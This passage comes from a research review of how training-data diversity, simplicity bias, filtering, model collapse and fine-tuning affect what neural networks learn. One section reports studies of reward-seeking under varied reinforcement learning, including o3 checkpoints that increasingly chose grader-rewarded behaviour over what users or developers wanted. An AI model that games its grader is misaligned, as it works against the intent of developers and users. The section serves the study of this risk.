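The network's internal structure differs too. Gibson and colleagues traced it by replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. When the network generalises, its first attention layer records which symbol came before each position. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and reads what followed them, a mechanism called an induction head. When the network memorises, it pools information from across the sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, and later layers use this vector to retrieve the stored probabilities.

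This network therefore still learns a representation of its training chains when diversity is low. To memorise K chains, it has to tell them apart and store a table for each, which may require more detail than the general method, but it has no mechanism for handling a new chain.

### More tasks from the wrong distribution

Passing a diversity threshold does not guarantee good performance on every new task. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, derived a formula for a case in which extra tasks can do harm. Their model sees pairs (x, y) that follow the rule

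y = x·w + noise

and has to predict y for a new x. The vector w defines the task. Training uses k different task vectors, from a distribution with covariance C_train, and the test tasks come from one with covariance C_test. For a simplified attention layer with very high-dimensional inputs, the error is

error ≈ a general term + tr(C_test K)/d

Here d is the number of dimensions, and K is now a matrix that depends on C_train and on the number of tasks, the amount of data and the sequence length. The general term depends on the overall variance of the test tasks but not on the directions in which they vary.

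Letey and colleagues suggest a simpler quantity for intuition, tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d. Suppose the training tasks vary in two directions, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If the test tasks have the same variances, the quantity is 1. It is about 0.56 if all the test variance (2 in total) lies in the first direction, and 5 if it all lies in the second, where the training tasks barely varied.

When the test tasks match the training tasks well, adding training tasks steadily reduces the error. When they match poorly, the error can fall and then rise, or rise throughout. This is probably because the training tasks all come from a fixed distribution, so adding more does not broaden it. The model estimates more accurately which directions matter in training, then relies on that estimate for test tasks it does not fit.

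The formula is exact only for the simplified model, but Letey and colleagues found that the alignment measure also predicts the errors of nonlinear transformers trained on the same kind of problem. They also show that training on the test distribution is not always best. The number of different examples is therefore a poor measure of useful diversity if the examples all vary in the same few ways.

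### One fact in many settings

A language model often has to recall a fact in wording it has not seen with that fact before. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built an artificial language to study how this ability depends on training. A fact in this language is a pair of tokens, and the model must produce the second after seeing the first, much as it would complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Each 50-token sequence follows one of ten templates, which supply background tokens and two slots for the fact. The templates differ in the statistics of their background tokens, in the positions of the slots, or in both.

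The researchers trained small transformers on 100 facts and varied only the number of templates in which each fact appeared, from one to nine. They tested each fact in the templates it had not appeared in. The total number of facts, templates and training steps stayed the same, so this experiment isolates variety better than the ones with photographs.

All the models eventually recalled every fact in familiar templates, but those that had seen each fact in more templates took longer. Performance in unfamiliar templates depended on how the templates differed:

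- When slot positions varied, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates were slow to learn where a fact belonged, or never learned it.
- When background statistics varied, models that had seen each fact in fewer than three templates got worse at predicting the background as training continued.
- In some of these setups, recall of the facts themselves never recovered from very low diversity, however long training continued.

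The best amount of variety also depended on how long the models were trained. Short runs worked best with an intermediate number of templates, while high variety helped only in longer runs. A short experiment could therefore make diverse data look harmful.

Behnia and colleagues took models trained on low-diversity data and retrained only the output layer on high-diversity data, but generalisation did not recover. The output layer is linear, so retraining it resembles fitting a linear probe. Its failure indicates that the final representation did not contain the needed information in a form that a linear layer could use. This is the most direct evidence here that narrow data can produce poorer features.

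Weights that generalise perfectly exist at every level of diversity, but training on low-diversity data did not find them. When the researchers transferred both the input embeddings and the output layer from a high-diversity model, the remaining layers could learn to recall facts in unfamiliar templates even from low-diversity data. Transferring only one of the two was not enough for factual recall. The failure to generalise came from the path training took, much as Kumar and colleagues proposed for their skulls.

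These models are tiny, with four layers, 32-dimensional representations and only three kinds of background token. Behnia and colleagues note that the setup reproduces an earlier result from larger models, which had better recall when trained on artificial biographies with more paraphrases. A real corpus mixes facts and phrasing in far less orderly ways, so the number of templates needed here is a poor guide to how many paraphrases a large model needs.

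### Variety or quantity?

Outside such experiments, larger datasets are usually also more varied, so it is hard to tell whether size or variety helps. The CoinRun results have this problem too, because 100,000 levels contain more distinct material as well as more kinds of layout. Harun and colleagues' class-count experiment gave evidence for variety, but Ramanujan and colleagues concluded in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) that the amount of data was the main influence on how well models coped with distribution shift.

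Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained image networks on different datasets, fine-tuned them on a new task, and measured how well their accuracy held up when the test data differed from the fine-tuning data. Their main test used the WILDS camera-trap photographs, with shifted test images from cameras not seen in fine-tuning. When they pretrained on a quarter as many ImageNet classes, with four times as many images per class, the fine-tuned networks were just as robust.

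The two results may be compatible because the studies tested their networks differently. Harun and colleagues froze their networks and probed for new classes, while Ramanujan and colleagues fine-tuned theirs and tested the same species at new locations. Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of training losses showed a similar contrast between frozen and fine-tuned networks. Fine-tuning may therefore conceal or replace poor final-layer features.

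The range of variety also differed. A quarter of ImageNet's classes is still about 250, while the most varied of Harun and colleagues' subsets had 100. If extra classes help less and less, going from 10 to 100 could matter a great deal and going from 250 to 1,000 very little. Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold fits this pattern, since the network already generalises indefinitely above it. No one has yet shown where such a threshold lies for natural images, and it probably depends on the later task.

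A developer who plans to store a network's vectors and search them for unforeseen categories has good reason to pay for more kinds of training photograph. A developer who will instead fine-tune the whole network for a known set of species may do as well with more photographs of fewer kinds.

### Broad data, similar models

Variety within a training set is also different from variety between models. If several developers train on the same broad collection of web pages, each model may have rich features, but those features could be much the same across models.

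Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of image classifiers, image generators and small language models, and controlled how much training data each pair shared. For each level of overlap, they trained ten pairs of image models or six pairs of text models, then compared their representations with centred kernel alignment. In nearly all cases, models that shared more data had more similar representations. The same was true of models that shared more tasks, and similarity rose most when both kinds of overlap increased together.

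Models that share tasks usually also share data. To separate the two, Li and colleagues made a set of images that each showed a coloured shape and a digit. They trained pairs of models on the same images but varied how much the two models' tasks overlapped. At the lowest overlap, one model learned to name shapes and the other digits. At the highest, both learned to name shape, digit and colour together.

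This holds the images constant, but it also raises the number of classes from 8 or 10 to 800. The models might become more alike because their tasks overlap, or because predicting finer labels requires each model to represent more of what is in the image. Comparing two pairs of models with equally detailed labels but different amounts of task overlap would distinguish these explanations.

The second possibility would fit the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a proposal that models converge as they grow because they learn more and more of the same tasks. On that view, broad training would give each model more features and leave fewer differences between models. Similarity is therefore not a sign of representational collapse, and two models could have a high alignment score because both distinguish everything in the images. Li and colleagues are concerned instead that models with similar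 representations may make the same mistakes or give similarly limited answers.

### What varied reinforcement learning selects

In all these experiments, variety favours one method that works in many situations over several methods that each work in one. The researchers wanted this in the CoinRun and Markov chain experiments. In reinforcement learning, however, the method that works everywhere may be what researchers call reward-seeking, which means finding out what earns reward and doing that, whether or not the developers intended it.

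Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework that describes which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

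Training on more environments gives strategies that work in all of them an advantage over tricks that work in only one. Suppose a training run makes 10,000 updates, spread evenly over its environments, and each environment has a trick that works only there. Increasing the number of environments from ten to 1,000 cuts the number of updates that can reinforce each trick from 1,000 to ten, while all 10,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere.

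An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explores the same idea with a toy model in which enough diversity can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start. The boundary between the two outcomes is almost a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold fall in the initial probability of reward-seeking requires diversity to grow by a roughly constant factor.

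Varied training should strengthen other general skills as well as reward-seeking. A commenter on *Physics of RL* points out that arithmetic, for example, also generalises well across environments. Whether a model comes to rely on reward-seeking rather than skills specific to each environment depends on how well reward-seeking transfers and how quickly the model could learn the specific skills.

Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run and taught each that its grader rewarded one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader rewarded. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, comparing versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found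 no effect. Both experiments compared different amounts of reinforcement learning, so neither tests the prediction about variety. A direct test would give two copies of one model the same number of updates, one in a few environments and the other in many, and compare how often each chooses the behavior its grader rewards.

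## What happens to signals that training ignores or filters out?

Varied training data help only if the network uses the variety. If nearly every badger in the training images stands in front of trees, a network can reach a low loss by using the trees and ignoring the striped face. Developers can also filter a signal out of the data before training. And a series of models trained on each other's output can lose rare content without anyone choosing to remove it.

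### The simplest feature that works

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues measured it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), using datasets in which they controlled every feature. They defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes. A feature that separates two classes at a single threshold needs one piece, and a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four pieces.

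In one dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks trained on these pairs reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. Swapping in random photographs hardly changed their accuracy, while swapping in random digits reduced it to chance. The photographs were learnable too, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% when trained on them without the digits.

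The bias toward simple features persisted in a synthetic dataset with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, all perfectly predictive. It could also lower accuracy without distribution shift. In another dataset, where the simple feature was 95% accurate and the complex ones were perfectly predictive, networks scored about 95% on test data. With the simple feature removed, they scored 100%. Neither ensembles nor adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, made the networks use the complex features.

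Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use semi-synthetic data because its features are easier to define. Natural photographs rarely contain two signals that each predict the label perfectly, so the effect may be less extreme in practice.

A network can also ignore a feature in its output while keeping some trace of it internally. For the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained small networks on the same digits and photographs. In five networks that relied mainly on the digits, a linear probe on the middle layers told cars from trucks with 65.1% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The probe was large enough to have learned part of the task itself, so the networks may have represented less than this figure suggests.

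### How one feature starves another

Gradient starvation is one explanation for simplicity bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea for networks trained with cross-entropy loss.

When the correct species leads by a margin m, the gradient of the two-species loss, ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), with respect to that margin has size

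1/(1 + eᵐ)

The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.0067 at a margin of 5, which is about 75 times smaller. This factor multiplies a photograph's contribution to the update of every weight. Once the model reaches a margin of 5 on a photograph by using the trees, that photograph contributes almost nothing to learning the stripes, even if the stripes are equally predictive.

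Suppose a linear classifier starts with zero weights, both features predict the species perfectly, and the tree signal is five times as strong as the stripe signal. With very small steps, a feature of strength s adds to the total margin m at the rate s²/(1 + eᵐ), so the trees always contribute 25 times as much as the stripes. If the classifier trained on the stripes alone (s = 1), it would reach a margin of 5 at about t = 152. If it trains on both features, the stripes have contributed only about 0.32 to the margin by then, and the trees about 7.96.

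A badger in a meadow would still have a small margin, so it would keep producing large updates to the stripe weights. Gradient starvation is therefore worst when the stronger feature is nearly always present, which makes it partly a problem of narrow data.

Pezeshki and colleagues define feature A as starving feature B if making A stronger lowers the trained network's response to B. They prove that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a network wide enough to behave like a linear model. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores, (λ/2)ŷ², where ŷ is the network's score for an example. Smaller scores keep the gradient factor from vanishing.

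Researchers tested spectral decoupling, a training penalty, on coloured digits that a network had to sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9). Colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. The network scored 23.7% on the test images with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling. The penalised network had still learned colour. When the researchers left only colour in the images, both networks scored 9.4%, but the penalised one was less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. The result shows that the training data contained the neglected signal. However, the researchers tuned every method on the test distribution, so a developer who did not know what shift to expect might not recover that signal.

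The task was to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. Ordinary training scored 94.6% on average but only 40.4% on the worst group, blond men. A variant of spectral decoupling scored 91.6% on average and 83.2% on the worst group.

Yunis notes that the method needs data in which the simple feature is not perfectly predictive. Penalising large scores also doesn't always improve features, since a similar penalty made them transfer worse in Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of losses. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that starvation can even be useful when the dominant feature works equally well on the later data, because leaving the weaker features unlearned protects the network from overfitting.

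### Making networks disagree

If one network uses the trees, a developer can push a second to use something else. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do this with a method called D-BAT. They train the first network as usual, then train the second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on a separate set of unlabelled images. With two classes, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

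−ln(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

where p₁ and p₂ are the first network's probabilities for the two classes, and q₁ and q₂ are the second's. If the first network gives "fox" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 1.71 when the second also gives 0.9, and about 0.20 when it gives 0.1.

Suppose the first network classifies an unlabelled photograph of a badger in a meadow as a fox because there are no trees. The second network can use the stripes to disagree about this photograph and still fit the training labels. The method therefore needs unlabelled images that combine the features in ways the training set does not. Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for two binary features, that the second network then uses the feature the first ignored.

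The table gives the accuracy of the better of the two networks.

| Test | Ordinary training (%) | D-BAT, unlabelled images from the test distribution (%) | D-BAT, other unlabelled images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit joined to a coat or dress | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

In the first two tests the digit was random, so a network that relied on it scored close to chance. The choice of unlabelled images mattered most for cars and trucks, where pictures of frogs, cats and other objects helped only a little. Gains were also small on some natural datasets, such as a rise from 86.0% to 88.7% for birds photographed against misleading backgrounds. The method can fail if the unlabelled images are easy to distinguish from the training images. The second network can then agree with the first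 on anything that looks like training data and disagree with it on everything else, without learning a new feature.

*Learning Diverse Representations for Fast Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Pace, Russo and Shanahan, 2020) offers more direct evidence about representations. The researchers trained several networks together and penalised any information that the final-layer vectors shared among examples with the same label. (The penalty was limited to such examples because networks that predict the same label must share information about it.) They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on 500 coloured digits in which only shape was informative. The classifier scored 69.8% with two diverse networks and 56.8% with an ordinary one, out of a possible 75%. The ordinary network's final layer therefore made little information about shape available. Using more than two networks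 did not help, and with five the score fell to 65.2%.

### How different must the environments be?

Another approach is to collect labelled data from several environments, such as different cameras, and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. A feature whose relation to the label changes, like the trees, is spurious. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ask how much the environments must differ for this to work. They measure diversity by γ, roughly the largest gap between environments in the average value of a spurious feature when the reliable features are held fixed.

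If trees accompany badgers equally often at every camera, γ is zero. In the linear model that Zhou and colleagues analyse, no amount of data can then separate the reliable features from the spurious ones. Above zero, the number of examples needed from each environment grows as

n ∝ k(d − k)/(Eγ²)

where d is the number of dimensions, k the number of reliable ones and E the number of environments. Halving γ makes the requirement four times as large, so a few very different cameras can be worth more than many similar ones.

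Every spurious direction has to vary across environments, so a large γ is not enough if only one spurious feature varies. For example, the cameras might differ in how many trees are in their pictures but all take their badger photographs at night. The differences between E environments can cover at most E − 1 directions. If four of 20 dimensions are reliable, the other 16 are spurious, so the general guarantee needs at least 17 environments, although fewer can suffice when the spurious features have a simpler structure.

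Even with enough data, the problem may take too much computation to solve. Zhou and colleagues show that exhaustive search can solve some cases that no efficient algorithm can, if an unproved assumption about the difficulty of a related search problem holds. In their synthetic tests, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

In other synthetic tests, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of reliable features correctly identified from 0.20 to 1.0. The evidence from real photographs is weaker. On the celebrity faces, accuracy for the worst group under ordinary training rose from 76% to 89% in the "high diversity" condition. But the researchers created that condition by removing a spurious correlation that all the environments shared. Removing it would help any method, whether or not the environments differed.

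Yunis looked for methods that need no extra environments or unlabelled data. The first method trains a series of networks on the same examples and prevents each new network from using the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix in the earlier networks. On the images that join digits with photographs, this led later networks to use the photographs. Swapping the digits reversed nearly all of the first network's predictions, while swapping cars and trucks made later networks misclassify more than 60% of images.

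The method did not carry over to larger image networks. Linear probes on a new task scored 30.4% with an ensemble trained this way and 29.8% with an ordinary ensemble, whose members differed only in their random starting weights. The barred networks' representations were also about as similar to each other, measured by centred kernel alignment, as those of ordinary networks, so they had probably relearned the same features in a different arrangement. Penalising the alignment score directly worked better, clearly improving on ordinary ensembles of image networks.

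In language models, none of the methods that Yunis tried beat an ordinary ensemble at predicting text from a new distribution. The methods included penalising similar representations, penalising similar predictions, and reweighting tokens according to earlier models' errors or confidence. The reported comparisons show no significant gain, although Yunis summarises the work as extending the benefits to language modelling. Differences in random starting weights may already provide as much useful variety as these penalties can add, so the result does not establish that language models use every helpful feature in their data.

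### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar vectors

A network may also lack the features to recognise that an input is new. Suppose it has learned to tell foxes from badgers by coat colour and represents nothing else. A red squirrel then gets the same vector as a fox. Researchers who study uncertainty call it feature collapse when a network maps an unfamiliar input onto the representation of a familiar one. No detector that uses only the vector can tell the squirrel from a fox. Tests on foxes and badgers alone would not reveal the problem.

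A classifier can be confidently wrong without feature collapse. Suppose it represents foxes near (2, 0) and badgers near (−2, 0), and its margin for "fox" is twice the first coordinate. A squirrel at (2, 0) gets a probability of 0.98 for "fox". This is feature collapse, because the squirrel's vector cannot be distinguished from a fox's. An otter at (5, 8) gets a probability above 0.9999, but its representation is fine. The classifier is overconfident, and a detector that measured distance could reject the otter because it lies far from every fox.

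Most of the evidence concerns outputs, so it does not distinguish between these two cases. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the networks that ignored cars and trucks gave almost the same scores when a zero was paired with a truck, a combination absent from training. A detector based only on the scores would have missed the change. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested them on images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with different classes. Ordinary ensembles gave many of these images a probability above 0.9 for one of the five familiar classes, while most of the probabilities from D-BAT ensembles were below 0.7. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2% for D-BAT and 92% for ordinary ensembles. D-BAT had the advantage of training with unlabelled images from the other five CIFAR-10 classes.

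Feature collapse also limits how much tightly clustered classes can help a network detect unfamiliar images, since such an image stands out only if its vector lands between the clusters. One remedy is to constrain the network so that very different inputs can't get nearly identical vectors. But this can also make the network preserve differences that nobody needs, such as camera noise.

### Filtering the training data

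Developers often remove toxic text from a language model's pretraining data. The model then sees few examples of such text and can be worse at recognising it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Longpre and colleagues in which toxicity filters made a model worse at identifying toxic text and less accurate on most kinds of question answering.

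Li and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions has to let their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. They define a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other feature. If N directions share M dimensions, the highest entanglement among them is at least

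√((N − M)/((N − 1)M))

If the directions for toxicity and informal style have a cosine of 0.8, moving a vector one unit along the toxicity direction also moves it 0.8 units along the informal-style direction. Trying to suppress one therefore changes the other.

The researchers first trained small transformers on 12 kinds of sequence, with only four dimensions to represent them, so the bound is about 0.43. When four of the 12 kinds were rare in training, their directions were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of the rare kinds, the entanglement of those directions fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

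In a more realistic test, the researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum with a great deal of abuse. The forum's share ranged from 0% to 25%. They then trained a linear probe on each attention head to recognise toxic statements. The probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the 25% model than in the model without forum text, but the number of heads whose probes were especially accurate also grew.

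Li and colleagues use these accurate heads to steer the model, shifting the activations of 30 heads away from the toxicity direction while the model writes. Unsteered models became more toxic as the share of forum text in their training data rose, but when steering was applied, models trained on some toxic data produced less toxic output than models trained on none, up to a certain share. The researchers regard 25% as excessive and included it to make sure they had covered the best amount.

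This is good evidence that a model can represent a property better when its training data contain more examples of it. The cause is less certain, because the models trained on forum text also saw more text, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. The forum's slang and subject matter may also have helped, along with its toxicity. Training two models on the same clean text, one with polite forum posts added and the other with an equal amount of abusive posts, would separate these explanations.

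Developers can also label toxic text instead of removing it, so the model can learn both what such text looks like and when not to write it. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues attached either a toxicity score or a written instruction about toxicity to training samples. The instructions worked better. They lowered the probability of toxic output by up to 61%, preserved accuracy on five standard tasks and improved the detection of biased text.

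Whether to keep such data depends on what the developer wants the model to know. A model has to recognise insults to avoid or moderate them. But the developer may not want it to learn how to make a biological weapon, and a poorer representation of those instructions would then count as success. The filter could still do unwanted damage if it also removed ordinary biology. Researchers could check for this by comparing the model with one trained after random deletion, testing both on the biology they should have kept.

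### Model collapse without a filter

Shumailov and colleagues observed model collapse in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model. Rare content can vanish even without a filter, because a finite sample can miss it by chance. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a pangolin, and each model learns from 1,000 pictures generated by the previous one. The chance that the first sample contains no pangolin is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 37%. If that happens, later models that only copy the frequencies in their data can't bring the pangolin back.

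The simplest continuous case is a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. Each generation draws n samples from the current Gaussian, computes their mean and variance, and uses these to define the next one. Because the samples lie closer, on average, to their own mean than to the true mean, the variance around their own mean is expected to be

(1 − 1/n) × the current variance

After t generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ times the original. With n = 100, it falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original, after 100 generations. A few series that happen to keep a large variance raise this average well above the median, which is only about 13%.

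The mean also drifts. After the same 100 generations, its expected squared distance from the starting point is about 63% of the original variance. Together with the roughly 37% that remains within each series, this equals the original variance, so the combined output of many independent series would be as spread out as the original data, even though each model had narrowed around a different point.

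Critics reply that the calculation assumes each generation discards all earlier data. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that some predictions of collapse rest on conditions that poorly match real practice, and that several prominent scenarios are easy to avoid. In the Gaussian example, if 10 of every 100 training examples come at random from the original data, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value instead of falling towards zero.

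Keeping all the data works even better. If each generation adds 100 new samples to a growing collection and fits all of it, the t-th fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(100t²), because each new batch is a smaller share of the collection. The expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of its original value, however many generations follow. Any pangolins in the original photographs also remain in the training data for every later model.

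These calculations describe sampling error in a very simple model. They leave out errors that a real network makes even with unlimited data. They also assume developers can still find the original data, but human-written and model-generated text may be hard to tell apart on the open web. A Gaussian has no internal features, so its collapse is not evidence about a neural network's representations.

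### Lost variety in a single generation

A model can also produce less varied output than its training data before any successor learns from it. In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) gave language models the first few tokens of passages from their training data and compared the models' continuations with the real ones.

They use a conditional version of the Vendi score. If H is the logarithm of the ordinary Vendi score, the conditional score is

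exp[H(openings and continuations together) − H(openings alone)]

The subtraction removes variety that comes from the openings. Most openings have only one real continuation, so the method pools evidence from openings with similar embeddings. The table gives scores for 20,000 samples from models with about a billion parameters.

| Source of the continuations | OLMo | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|
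| Training data | 338.6 | 262.6 | 260.0 |
| Sampling from all the model's probabilities | 297.3 | 241.8 | 238.5 |
| Sampling without the least likely tokens | 287.3 | 232.2 | 229.6 |
| Always choosing the most likely token | 218.9 | 176.4 | 179.4 |

Always choosing the most likely token lowered the score by 31–35%, but that method discards variety by design. Sampling from the model's full probabilities is a fairer test, because a model that matched the data perfectly should reproduce its variety. The scores were still 8–12% lower. The gap also appeared in models with up to seven billion parameters and in image generators compared with real photographs. It was smaller after longer openings, which leave fewer plausible continuations.

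These models had learned to predict their training text, so the gap doesn't depend on the rewards and penalties of preference training. Some of the gap may be harmless, because training data contain typing errors and garbled text, and a model that produced fewer of these would score lower without losing anything of value. Wu and Farnia also counted kinds of meaning in the continuations and found the same ordering, which suggests that such errors don't explain the whole gap.

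They recovered some of the missing variety without retraining. They generated ten continuations for each opening and gave more weight to the less common kinds, while keeping the result close to the model's original output. In this separate test, OLMo's score rose from 366.4 to 376.8. The method creates no new text, so this part of the gap arose because OLMo gave too little probability to continuations it could already write.

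## What does further training on narrow data do to a model with rich features?

Fine-tuning starts with a model that already has many features, so narrow data can degrade features that pretraining built, rather than just prevent features from forming. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a general language model to label film reviews as positive or negative, nothing in the reviews rewards the model for keeping the features it uses to match a question with its paraphrase.

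### Probing a model on tasks outside its fine-tuning

Aghajanyan and colleagues tested for this kind of representational collapse with linear probes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on film reviews and then probed it on six other language tasks. On all six, ordinary fine-tuning produced worse representations than the alternatives they tried.

They then fine-tuned the film-review model on three more tasks in turn: matching questions with answers, spotting duplicate questions, and judging whether one text implies another. After each stage they trained a new probe to classify film reviews. With ordinary fine-tuning, the probes got worse as the model was trained on more tasks. Each probe was new, so an outdated output layer can't explain the decline.

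Their remedy, R3F, adds a small amount of random noise z to the embedded input x and penalises any change in the model's predicted probabilities p:

L = task loss + λ [KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + z)) + KL(p(x + z) ‖ p(x))]

KL is again the divergence between two distributions, and the noise has a scale of 0.00001. R3F needs one extra forward pass, whereas earlier methods needed extra forward and backward passes to search for the most damaging noise. A variant, R4F, also limits how strongly the output layer can amplify a change in the representation. With R4F, a multilingual model's average accuracy across 15 languages rose from 80.9% to 81.4%, with gains in every language except Swahili.

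The penalty in R3F discourages abrupt changes in the output without referring to the pretrained model, so any protection of old features is indirect. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) proposes a more direct penalty on the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained representations. This penalty ignores differences that a chosen class of functions can undo, such as a constant added to every vector. The paper also cites evidence that resetting the top layers can improve fine-tuning, so preserving every layer is not always best.

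These probing experiments establish that the fine-tuning method matters. They say less about narrow data, because all the methods trained on the same examples.

### How a random output layer distorts good features

A developer who adapts a pretrained network to new classes usually gives it a new output layer with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that this random start causes much of the damage. (This is a different Kumar from the one who led the skull experiments.)

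An example with two inputs shows the mechanism. Suppose the correct answer is y = x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has produced the right feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The output layer is a single weight v, so the prediction is vh. x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example.

If the developer freezes the feature and trains only v, it reaches 1 and the model is correct on all inputs. Now suppose the developer trains everything, starting from v = 0:

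- The gradient for b₂ is proportional to x₂, which is always 0, so b₂ stays at 1.
- The early predictions are too small, so training increases both v and b₁.
- With very small steps, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1. Training stops when vb₁ = 1, which happens at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27.

The model now fits every training example, but it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the input (0, 1). Training changed the feature for inputs like the training data but not for others, and both kinds of input depend on the same output weight, v. Stopping early doesn't help, because v never rises above 0.79 during training. If the developer first trains v alone and then trains everything, v starts the second stage at 1, so there is no error left to correct and the feature does not change.

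Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. The result holds when the pretrained features are close to ideal and the test inputs vary in directions absent from the fine-tuning data. If the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better in-distribution because it can correct them.

They tested the prediction on ten distribution shifts, using image networks pretrained on large collections. In one dataset, the bear images used for fine-tuning showed black bears and sloth bears, while the shifted test images showed brown bears and polar bears.

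| Test images | Train everything (%) | Train output layer only (%) | Output layer first, then everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, average of six datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Out-of-distribution, average of ten shifts | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| New subtypes of 17 kinds of animal | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Photographs, clip art and paintings, after fine-tuning on sketches | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
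| A close replica of the original dataset | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Training only the output layer was more accurate than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were datasets that closely replicate the fine-tuning data, as the theory predicts. Full fine-tuning was also more accurate on the new animal subtypes, by 71% to 66%, when the researchers started from a network with poorer features. Even when they chose the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted images, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the output layer alone.

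The measured changes in the features fit the theory less closely. In the linear model, features for inputs outside the training directions do not change. In the animal network, full fine-tuning moved the vectors of in-distribution images by an average of 0.0188 and those of out-of-distribution images by 0.0167, a difference of only about 13%. Training the output layer first cut both figures to about 0.001. That reduction supports the remedy, but it does not show whether uneven change causes the loss of accuracy in real networks.

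Fine-tuning can also distort features without collapsing them. In the example, the fine-tuned feature still varies with both x₁ and x₂, but in the wrong proportion. A count of directions, such as effective rank, would be 1 both before and after fine-tuning.

### Traces of a narrow topic

Fine-tuning on one subject can also affect a language model's activations on text about other subjects. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as treating false claims about baking as true or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the texts.

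These average differences revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. When the researchers added a scaled copy of the difference to the activations of a model fine-tuned on baking and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing a method for baking cakes. They also gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. It identified at least the broad topic for 91% of the models after no more than five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

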